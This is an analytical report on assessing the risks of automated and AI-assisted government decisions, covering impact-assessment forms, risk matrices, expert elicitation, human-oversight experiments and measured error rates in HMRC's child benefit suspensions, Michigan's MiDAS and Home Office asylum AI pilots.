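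Under German administrative law, by contrast, an authority may issue a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An agency could thus automate a refusal for a missing payslip more easily than one that depends on whether the applicant's marriage is genuine. This rule misses cases like the undelivered notice, where the refusal required no judgement but could still have led to a wrongful deportation.

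The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22. It allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Many asylum claims depend on this type of information, but a residence permit renewal might involve none of it.

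These safeguards mostly help after the decision. They would not help the applicant who moved house unless the agency also waited for proof that she had received the notice.

### What scoring forms do well

One reason to keep a scoring form despite these weaknesses is that it takes little work. According to the start page of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an earlier version had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. Google's STPA pilot took five months. A department with forty small systems can't analyse all of them in such depth, but a quick form can help it choose the few that deserve the effort. Any government may also reuse the Canadian tool free of charge.

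Another advantage is consistency. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which presented the form while the government was still developing it, said the form would give researchers and civil society a standardised way to monitor and compare the decisions the government was automating. This has partly happened. The work permit tools and the insurance model come from different departments, but anyone can compare their points because both were assessed with the same questions.

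Publication also lets outsiders check an assessment. The Government of Canada released the work permit assessment on its open data portal in September 2023, with the department's reasons for each answer. Outsiders can read why the department considered the impacts reversible and disagree. It answered a question about reversibility with a paragraph about backlogs, which might never have come to light in a confidential expert report. Outsiders can also check the weights, because the government has published code for the tool that includes the weight in each answer's label. For example, an answer labelled "item1-3" is worth three points.

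The critics' main concern is that departments assess themselves. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a report on impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy, warns against relying by default on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics. It argues that institutions construct an "impact" when they decide what to evaluate, and that a poor assessment can make harms harder to measure or contest. On the Canadian form, a harm that no question covers, such as the harm to people whose claims the insurance model might wrongly close, adds nothing to the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have recognised this, because its 2024 review proposed asking about the impact on people "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system".

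AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and calls for mandatory safety cases, in which a department would have to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for its intended use. It compares its proposed safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case would reverse the treatment of missing information, because a department that didn't know its system's error rate would have an incomplete argument instead of a low score. It would also take far longer than 35 minutes, and no department could prove by testing alone that wrongful removals are extremely rare. Safety cases are therefore better suited to systems that could lead to someone being deported or a child being taken into care than to routine office tools.

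A smaller change would keep the form but place a system in at least Level III if the department answered "irreversible" or "unknown" to the question about reversibility, whatever the system's other points and safeguards. An official would then have to make every final decision. The main difficulty is that departments would have a stronger motive to answer "reversible", and they could easily justify that answer by citing the right to reapply. The question would have to be about the effect on the person rather than the legal act, for example whether the department can discover and correct a mistake before the applicant loses her job or home or has to leave the country.

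## Experiments on people who rate risks and review decisions

A form can reserve irreversible decisions for officials only if someone first rates the harm as irreversible. The official can then protect the applicant only by noticing when the system is wrong. Researchers have run experiments on both tasks, but mostly with members of the public or professionals outside government.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

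The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means over 90%, "unlikely" under 33% and "very unlikely" under 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each of these terms conveyed. Their estimates differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had access to those meanings.

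Budescu (2016), summarising later experiments for the panel, reports that the public in every sample took the statements to be much closer to 50% than intended. One group saw the words with a separate translation table. Another saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", which helped readers a great deal.

Australia's guidance keeps its percentages apart from its matrix, the arrangement that worked less well. The official meanings of the probability terms also differ, even between two Australian matrices. A minister who reads that wrongful removals are "very unlikely" could imagine almost any small number. Writing "about one renewal in 10,000, or five people a year" adds one line and leaves much less room for interpretation.

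These readers judged sentences about the climate, and officials who use the same form every week may learn its definitions. But professionals also disagree about such words. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) mention intelligence analysts who interpreted "serious possibility" as odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20.

### One hazard in several cells

People who agree on what the words mean may still disagree on the rating. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. They found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. They attributed the differences to worldviews and beliefs that assessors seldom state. This problem would remain even if a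 matrix had none of the mathematical faults that Cox identified.

At the permit agency, one assessor may rate a wrongful removal as moderate because she sees it as an administrative mistake that a court can annul, while her colleague rates it as severe because he thinks it ruins a life. If both consider it rare, the risk on the Australian matrix is low by her rating and medium by his, so only his rating triggers a full assessment. More training won't resolve this, because they disagree about values, so the severity table has to specify how severe a wrongful removal is. The agency should also have its assessors rate each hazard alone before they meet, and keep the separate ratings, because an agreed "medium" doesn't show that they disagreed.

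*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing such judgements with 64 observable factors. An assessor would record whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how often incidents have happened before, rather than guess how likely a bias incident is. Murphy and Matthews argue that teams have a motive to call risks manageable, since a higher rating can delay the launch. Two assessors will probably agree more often on whether a test took place than on how likely an incident is.

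Two raters could agree and both be wrong about the risk. The framework also adds up its factors, including how hard the harm is to remedy, so low scores on other factors can offset an irreversible harm, as they do on the Canadian form. To test whether the factors reduce the spread in ratings, researchers could give the same system to twenty teams, ten with the list of factors and ten with an ordinary risk matrix.

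### Reading a matrix

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised trials on whether people can read a matrix that someone else has filled in. In the first, 1,426 members of the British public saw one or two hypothetical flood risks, either in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text. Most people could answer basic questions, such as which risk was more likely. On 18 harder comparisons, they averaged 7.6 correct answers with a standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, which averaged 7.75, had a statistically significant advantage over the text.

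The second trial, with 1,273 people, changed the labels on the axes. The researchers told everyone that each band stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one before. People who saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 got an average of 7.6 of the 18 comparisons right, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 right. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels.

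The grid itself seems to have mattered much less. A group that saw only text, with the fivefold labels and a separate key, averaged 10.9, while the matching group with a standard matrix averaged 10.3. Text did worse when the researchers replaced the key with longer sentences that gave extra information but didn't show the full range of either scale.

This result is relevant to the permit agency's repaired matrix, which numbered its tenfold bands from 1 to 3 and added the numbers. The hidden software fault scored 5 and the file mix-up 4, so the two risks look almost equal. If the agency labelled the bands 1, 10 and 100 and multiplied the numbers instead, the scores would be 1,000 and 100. The order would be the same, but the tenfold gap would be clear.

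The trials also asked people to choose between reducing a flood's likelihood by one band and reducing its impact by one band, at the same cost. They chose to reduce impact slightly more often, about 55% of the time. This is some evidence for giving severity extra weight, but much less weight than it gets under a rule that rates every severe harm high.

Most participants had little experience with matrices, and none had to decide which cell a hazard belonged in. Even with the better labels, people got about 40% of the comparisons wrong. Sutherland and colleagues accept that precise labels could make a rough assessment look more exact than it is, but they think vague words are the greater danger.

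### Asking experts for numbers

An agency that wants estimates before it has data can ask experts, but it needs a way to tell whose estimates to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, which tests experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know.

Each expert answers every question with a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. A test question for the permit agency might be how many of every 10,000 letters the post office returned last March.

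The *calibration score* measures whether the truth falls where the expert's probabilities imply. Over 20 test questions, it should be below the low figure once, between the low and middle figures nine times, between the middle and high figures nine times, and above the high figure once. If *pᵢ* is the expected share in each of these four intervals and *sᵢ* the observed share, the mismatch is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

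The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance have a mismatch *D* at least as large as the one observed. For a perfectly calibrated expert answering *N* questions, 2*ND* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability.

An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. The *information score* therefore measures how much more concentrated the expert's answers are than a probability spread evenly over the whole range of the panel's answers. For one question, the score is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the share of that range covered by interval *i*. The organisers average this score over the questions.

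An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers scale the weights so that they add up to one, then use them to average the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose the permit agency needs to know how many eligible applicants will miss the appeal deadline after a wrongful refusal. If more than 100 in 1,000 do, and the agency removes a tenth of them, it should expect about ten wrongful removals a year or more, at least twice the earlier estimate. It asks a manager, a caseworker and an immigration lawyer, with these invented results:

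| | Manager | Caseworker | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low figure | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between low and middle | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Between middle and high | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Above the high figure | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Information score | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weight | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| Chance that more than 100 in 1,000 miss the deadline | 1% | 5% | 50% |

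The manager gave the narrowest ranges, but half of them did not contain the true value, so he gets no weight. The lawyer gets slightly more weight than the caseworker because her answers were twice as informative. The pooled chance is 0.46 × 5% + 0.54 × 50%, or about 29%. The estimate would have been 19% with equal weights and 1% if the agency had asked only its manager.

### Do the weights help?

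Weights calculated from a set of test questions will look good on those same questions. A fair comparison sets some questions aside, calculates the weights from the rest and checks the pooled answers on the ones set aside. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this for 14 earlier studies, removing one question at a time. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of them. If each method were equally likely to win each study, Cooke's weights would win at least nine 21% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that they are better.

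Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises that expert's weight, and the method then uses the higher weight to predict the answer the expert got wrong. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the methods on 33 later studies, setting aside larger groups of questions. Cooke's weights did better in 26. If neither method were better and the studies were independent, Cooke's weights would do at least this well about once in 1,500 times.

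This is fairly good evidence, although the method's inventor helped produce it and measured success by his own combination of calibration and information. Equal weights remain a reasonable choice for a small office because they require no test and give nobody an official score of zero. But an equal-weight pool may produce a range too wide to settle a decision, and in the permit example the manager's overconfidence would lower the estimate.

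Finding test questions is the harder problem for AI. The lawyer may know how often people miss deadlines but not how often a new language model will invent a job duty, and questions about returned letters don't test knowledge of the model. Questions about an older model or another agency's system test it better, but the organisers have to assume that someone who judged that system well will also judge the new one well. Questions about rare errors are even harder to find, because few agencies know the true rate of anything that happens once in 100,000 renewals.

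An agency without suitable questions can still ask for ranges, pool them with equal weights and publish each expert's answer beside the pooled one. It can also keep the answers and score them after the first audit, so that the next panel has a track record. Expert answers can supply a prior, such as the even chance that conservative Bayesian inference might start from, or show that experts disagree too much for anyone to launch with confidence. They shouldn't count as test results, because the experts may all be relying on the same supplier's brochure.

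### Civil servants and algorithmic advice

Assessments often treat review by an official as a safeguard, but its value depends on how the official uses the system's advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it by showing people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert.

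Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. They call this *selective adherence*. In a third study, with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more aware of discrimination.

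That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have been careful because they knew researchers would see their answers. If the scandal is the reason, the effect could fade as people forget it.

The absence of automation bias here means only that people didn't trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Officials who accepted 95% of bad advice from both would also show no automation bias, but at the permit agency they would confirm 931 of the 980 wrongful refusals.

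Selective adherence would be hard to see in an agency's overall figures. Suppose 980 applicants are wrongly refused permits, half of them from a stereotyped minority, and officials correct 90% of the mistakes about the majority but only 70% of those about the minority. The agency could report that review corrects 80% of wrongful refusals, but 147 people in the minority would still be without permits, compared with 49 in the majority.

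### Overseers of a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers would correct an AI system that discriminated. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both gender and nationality.

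In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair AI and some had the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and also put Italians at a disadvantage. But none of them followed the advice blindly. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

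The Commission's accounts of the study emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both can be true, because advice that changes few decisions can still discriminate if it always disadvantages the same group. If a permit system recommended refusing 500 eligible people of one nationality, and its advice changed the official's decision in one in ten of those cases, 50 people would be refused permits they would otherwise have received.

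The payment complicates the result because participants could lose money by correcting the discrimination. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the researchers' measures (about 91% against 85%), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what people do when they are free to be fair, though it is quite a good model of an office where staff have targets to meet. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether they had been right.

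### From the experiment to the office

Participants in these studies were randomly assigned to see different labels or different AIs, so the labels and the AIs probably caused the differences between groups. An agency that only compared its careful officials with its hasty ones couldn't tell whether the software, the cases or the people caused any difference in results.

A participant who chooses between 12 pairs of applicants in an online session has no backlog or manager to worry about, and their choices cannot get anyone deported. An official who knows that a refusal can lead to deportation may read the file more closely than someone taking part for a few euros, but may also read it less closely if it is the eightieth that week.

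Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers had formal authority to override the result. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), explains that heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often left advisers unable to use this authority effectively.

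The same summary describes two medical experiments whose results look more worrying than those from the experiments with civil servants. In one, radiologists of all experience levels read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the other, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. These studies measured how much wrong advice harmed decisions, which is what a permit agency needs to measure. They did not test whether the same advice from a human would have done less harm. The agency should also test any explanations it adds to proposed refusals, since a neat reason could make a wrong refusal more convincing.

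### Making review work

In May 2026 the EDPS followed its report with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It covers whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, whether they do other tasks while they review, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. It also covers whether the institution records every override and periodically tests how operators decide without the system. These measures suit the problems that arose in Poland, but the checklist doesn't report how much each one improves decisions.

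The checklist recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. The permit example shows why independence matters. When one fallible official reviewed every proposed refusal, the total loss was 7,555 a year under the severity weights used to set the example's threshold, compared with 5,000 from approving everyone.

A second official could check only the 904 files that the first wants to refuse, with both having to agree before the agency refuses anyone. If the second is just as careful and makes independent mistakes, wrongful refusals fall from 49 to two or three. Missed cases rise from 145 to about 230, but the total loss drops to about 4,230, which is now lower than the loss from approving everyone. If the second official merely signs what the first has decided, the agency pays for the extra work and the total rises to about 8,460. The second official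 should therefore reach her own verdict before seeing the first one's, although both may still misread the same confusing document.

The checklist also recommends injecting false cases to keep operators alert, provided this harms nobody. A permit agency could add 60 files of people it knows to be eligible to the queue, each with a proposed refusal, and ensure that no real decision follows. If officials wrongly confirm three of the refusals, their error rate on such files is an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. As long as the planted files look like the others, this measures review under the real workload, which an online experiment can't do. Planted files would become more important as the system improved, because officials who rarely saw mistakes might stop looking for them.

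The EDPS checklist warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks. The permit system seems to fit this description, since careful officials would overturn about half of its proposed refusals. The agency could answer that they would intervene in only 2% of all renewals, and that even a good system would raise many false alarms because the base rate is low. That answer is fair if the system only picks out files for a closer look, but weak if it proposes a refusal, with reasons, and the official has to argue against it.

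Planted files also cannot test for every hazard. Two careful, independent officials could still confirm the refusal of the woman who moved house, because nothing in her file shows that she never received the request for her payslip.

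## Error rates measured in deployed systems

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested that the parent had left the country. It has since decided nearly all of these cases and published the results month by month. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined more than 60,000 findings of fraud in 2016 and 2017. As far as the published accounts show, neither programme used AI. HMRC matched two sets of records, and Michigan's computer applied fixed rules. But both agencies had to decide what to count as an error, as will any agency that uses AI.

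### Child benefit and travel records

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office to be compared with airline passenger data. The Home Office returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, and HMRC suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC says that this wasn't automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension by hand. In 2025, though, a match that passed a few routine checks was enough for a suspension.

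The travel data included trips that people had booked but not taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out and came home by ferry, or through Ireland and across the land border.

HMRC first ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants in 2024. Experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment and removed 527 people from the list of flagged claimants. HMRC suspended payments to another 3,656, and found that 2,245 of them were ineligible and 1,411 eligible. The wrongful suspensions affected only 0.7% of the sample but made up 39% of all suspensions, the same effect as in the permit example. Nobody investigated the claimants whom the match had not flagged, so the number of ineligible claimants it missed is unknown.

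For the full rollout, HMRC dropped the payroll check at the start because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The Home Office match also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents had to explain absences from before their child was born.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with 100 cases still open, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 61% of the suspensions in the decided cases were therefore wrong.

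The missing payroll check explains only part of this. HMRC brought back a simpler version in the autumn and used it to clear 5,327 families. If HMRC had run that check first, those families would have kept their payments, but about 49% of the remaining suspensions would still have been wrong.

The error rate was also higher in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Northern Ireland had so few of the cases that an agency looking only at the overall rate would not have noticed the difference.

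### The same suspensions, counted in December and in July

Marks's monthly figures show how much an error rate can depend on the date of the count:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as a share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
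| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

In December, the error rate among decided cases was 92%, which overstated the rate among all suspensions because eligible parents' cases were resolved sooner. These parents had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC could use payroll records to confirm that many of them were eligible. Ineligible claimants took longer to confirm, partly because HMRC had to give people time to answer before ending their payments.

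Figures from the first winter are still in circulation. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, citing The Guardian, instead describes the 17,048 as parents whose payments HMRC had wrongly stopped, and reports that just over 1,100 were ineligible and more than 5,500 cases were unresolved. But 17,048 is more than the number of claimants HMRC ever confirmed as eligible, so it must have resumed payments to at least about 2,500 people it later judged ineligible.

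The July figures depend on how HMRC treated missing evidence. If a claimant didn't reply, HMRC ended the payments and counted the person as ineligible. Some of these people may have been eligible but never opened the letter. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it probably accepted some who had left. If one in ten of the claimants counted as ineligible was really eligible, the share of wrong suspensions would rise from 61% to 65%. If one in ten of those counted as eligible was not, it would fall to 55%. In either case, more than half of the suspensions were wrong, but HMRC would have to trace a random sample from both groups to get a more exact figure.

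### Promised savings and actual harm

During the rollout, HMRC said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*. In the pilot, 61% of suspensions had been correct, which gave HMRC some reason for confidence. But HMRC had since changed the procedure, so the pilot's error rate no longer applied.

The savings were also lower than forecast. HMRC had assumed it would find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year and save £128 million. The first rollout found about 9,500 and saved an estimated £60 million, before costs. Each ineligible claim was worth about £6,300, almost exactly as forecast, so the shortfall came from finding fewer of them, partly because HMRC had paused new enquiries after the problems emerged. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be below the £350 million announced in 2024.

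A family with two children was losing about £45 a week. HMRC backdated the payments, so the harm was probably repairable for most families. Nobody knows how many fell behind on rent in the meantime, because HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to reinstate payments. HMRC pointed out that complaints had stayed low and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and many may not have tried.

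Since March 2026 HMRC has written to people first and suspended payments only if they don't reply within a month. An eligible parent who is wrongly matched now usually has to do some paperwork instead of going without payments for several weeks, so HMRC can tolerate more wrong matches. Marks reports that claimants were ineligible in almost half of the first 650 decided cases, compared with 39% in the first rollout. HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 enquiries by then, and the final share will be higher if ineligible claimants again take longer to confirm.

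### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the state charged a penalty of 400% and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone who had received $1,000 too much would owe $5,000.

The agency called the system a success. Suspected fraud had risen fivefold, and the agency's income from it had grown from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year, but every false accusation also increased these figures.

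The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of its later review, which covered the cases in which nobody had appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead. That figure comes from the first stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

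In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended to commit fraud. These people still suffered a wrongful adverse decision, because they owed only a repayment, not a penalty four times as large. The 85% figure therefore does not show how many of the people the computer accused had been paid correctly.

The review also provides evidence about people who didn't appeal. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, or 7% of the total, so they could have proved at most that many findings wrong. The review found about 44,000 more wrongful findings. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud. Among people who hadn't appealed, the agency reversed 70% of the findings overall. The appeals therefore overstated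 the error rate somewhat, but assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty would have understated it by much more.

Some people didn't respond because they didn't know they had been accused. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Teddy Broe, who said that the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using after his benefits ended. The agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and seized his tax refunds. Six months later it decided in his favour and returned the money.

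Returning the money did not repair all the harm. A lawyer for the claimants said the consequences included lost homes and bankruptcies (Michigan Public, *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*, 2022). When a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement, the state's attorney general said it "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2023). Claimants waited nearly nine years for the $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

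The number of errors doesn't measure how many people suffered such losses. In an interim report, the agency said that it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases and that in many cases it had never collected the penalty. People who weren't due a refund may still have lived for years with a debt they didn't owe.

### What the investigators added

The agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer to investigators, so the drop from 85% to 44% doesn't establish that investigators prevented half of the errors. For example, the cases that the computer decided by itself may have been the ones with the least information.

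Investigators at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency failed to prevent errors caused by averaging wages. The agency spread the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter evenly over its weeks, and its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to this practice. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her wages of about $460 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits without reporting it.

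An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have confirmed this finding. Without these cases, the reversal rate falls from 47.5% to about 20%. Staff reviewing a case could catch a misread document, but they couldn't protect anyone from a rule they also had to apply.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and Michigan's agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Michigan therefore cleared the claimant when evidence was missing, while HMRC ended the payments. This difference alone would make Michigan's error rate higher than HMRC's, even if both had been equally careless. An agency that reports an error rate should also report how many cases it decided by default.

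### Comparing the systems with staff

Officials also make wrong decisions on their own, so the useful comparison is between the system and the people who would otherwise do the work. HMRC's figures allow a rough comparison. Half of its other child benefit enquiries find fraud or error, as did about 40% of its former tax credit checks. The travel data pilot, at 61%, identified ineligible people more reliably than either, but the rollout, at 39%, did no better than the tax credit checks.

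The pilot is therefore a modest success for data matching combined with experienced staff. This success may partly reflect easier cases, because the other enquiries look for different things, such as teenagers who have left school. A higher share of correct suspensions also doesn't mean the pilot missed fewer ineligible people.

In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, Michigan's judges changed or reversed 41% of the agency decisions appealed to them. Comparing this with the similar 44% rate for fraud findings that involved an investigator doesn't show whether staff had improved, because the 41% covers appeals against all types of decision, while the 44% covers only fraud findings that nobody appealed.

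They also exclude missed cases. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the same agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Because this period overlaps with the pandemic, it is hard to attribute the payments to the return to human decisions. A state can try to recover money it paid by mistake, but a family that lost its house over a false debt may never get it back.

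Staff may accept wrong decisions, so the rate at which they overrule a system can understate its errors. Some agencies might still prefer this measure because they already have the records. Charette describes an American system for rating veterans' disabilities that made 1.4 million assessments. Officials overrode only 2% of them, although the system gave significantly higher benefits than human raters would have approved.

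### A language model in asylum cases

The UK Home Office has tested two AI tools on asylum work. One uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. Officials still decide each claim, but an official who overlooks part of an applicant's account could refuse someone who is in danger.

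The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots from 2024. Technical specialists checked every interview summary before an official saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials used the remaining summaries in 334 cases, and a comparison group decided 95 cases without summaries. Officials with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. Quality assessors looked at some of the decisions and upheld a similar proportion from both groups.

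The pilot had a comparison group, which is a clear advantage over anything HMRC or Michigan did. But specialists removed the tool's worst mistakes before officials used the summaries, so the officials never worked with the 9% known to be flawed, and the pilot tested the tool and the specialists together. The evaluation does not deduct the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved. Without the specialists, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would reach officials with an error or a gap, and the time saving suggests that officials would read the transcript less closely than before.

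The groups were also too small to rule out a serious effect on decisions. Suppose assessors normally fault 10% of decisions. Even if they had checked all 429 cases and found the same rate in both groups, the tool could still have raised the true rate by about seven percentage points. They checked only a sample, so the uncertainty was larger. The evaluation does not cover what happened to the applicants afterwards, such as whose appeals succeeded.

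It also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this was probably six of them. None of the eleven officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people often can't tell what has influenced them.

In April 2026 an MP asked what assessment the Home Office had made of the tools' error rates. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), repeated the 9% and 23% figures and said the summary tool was not yet in operational use. He gave no error rate for the policy search tool, which is already available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. In the pilot, users said the search tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. This figure measures user satisfaction, and a wrong answer with a plausible reference might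 also satisfy users.

The Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants when officials use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so applicants can't help find the errors. A parent who loses child benefit notices that the money has stopped, but an applicant who is refused asylum has no reason to suspect that a summary left out a threat she described.

### From fixed rules to AI, and from benefits to residence

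None of these percentages can be used to estimate another system's error rate. MiDAS's 85% reflects one set of rules and one way of counting errors, and a language model might do much better or worse. But an agency that uses AI will face the same difficulties in counting errors: some people never reply, cases close in an unrepresentative order, and staff may share the system's mistakes.

Correcting errors is likely to be harder with a language model. Once Michigan knew that wage averaging was wrong, it could look for every case where the agency had used it. HMRC could run the payroll check on all its open cases and clear 5,327 of them within weeks. A language model may leave out a different fact in each summary, so someone would have to compare every summary with its transcript.

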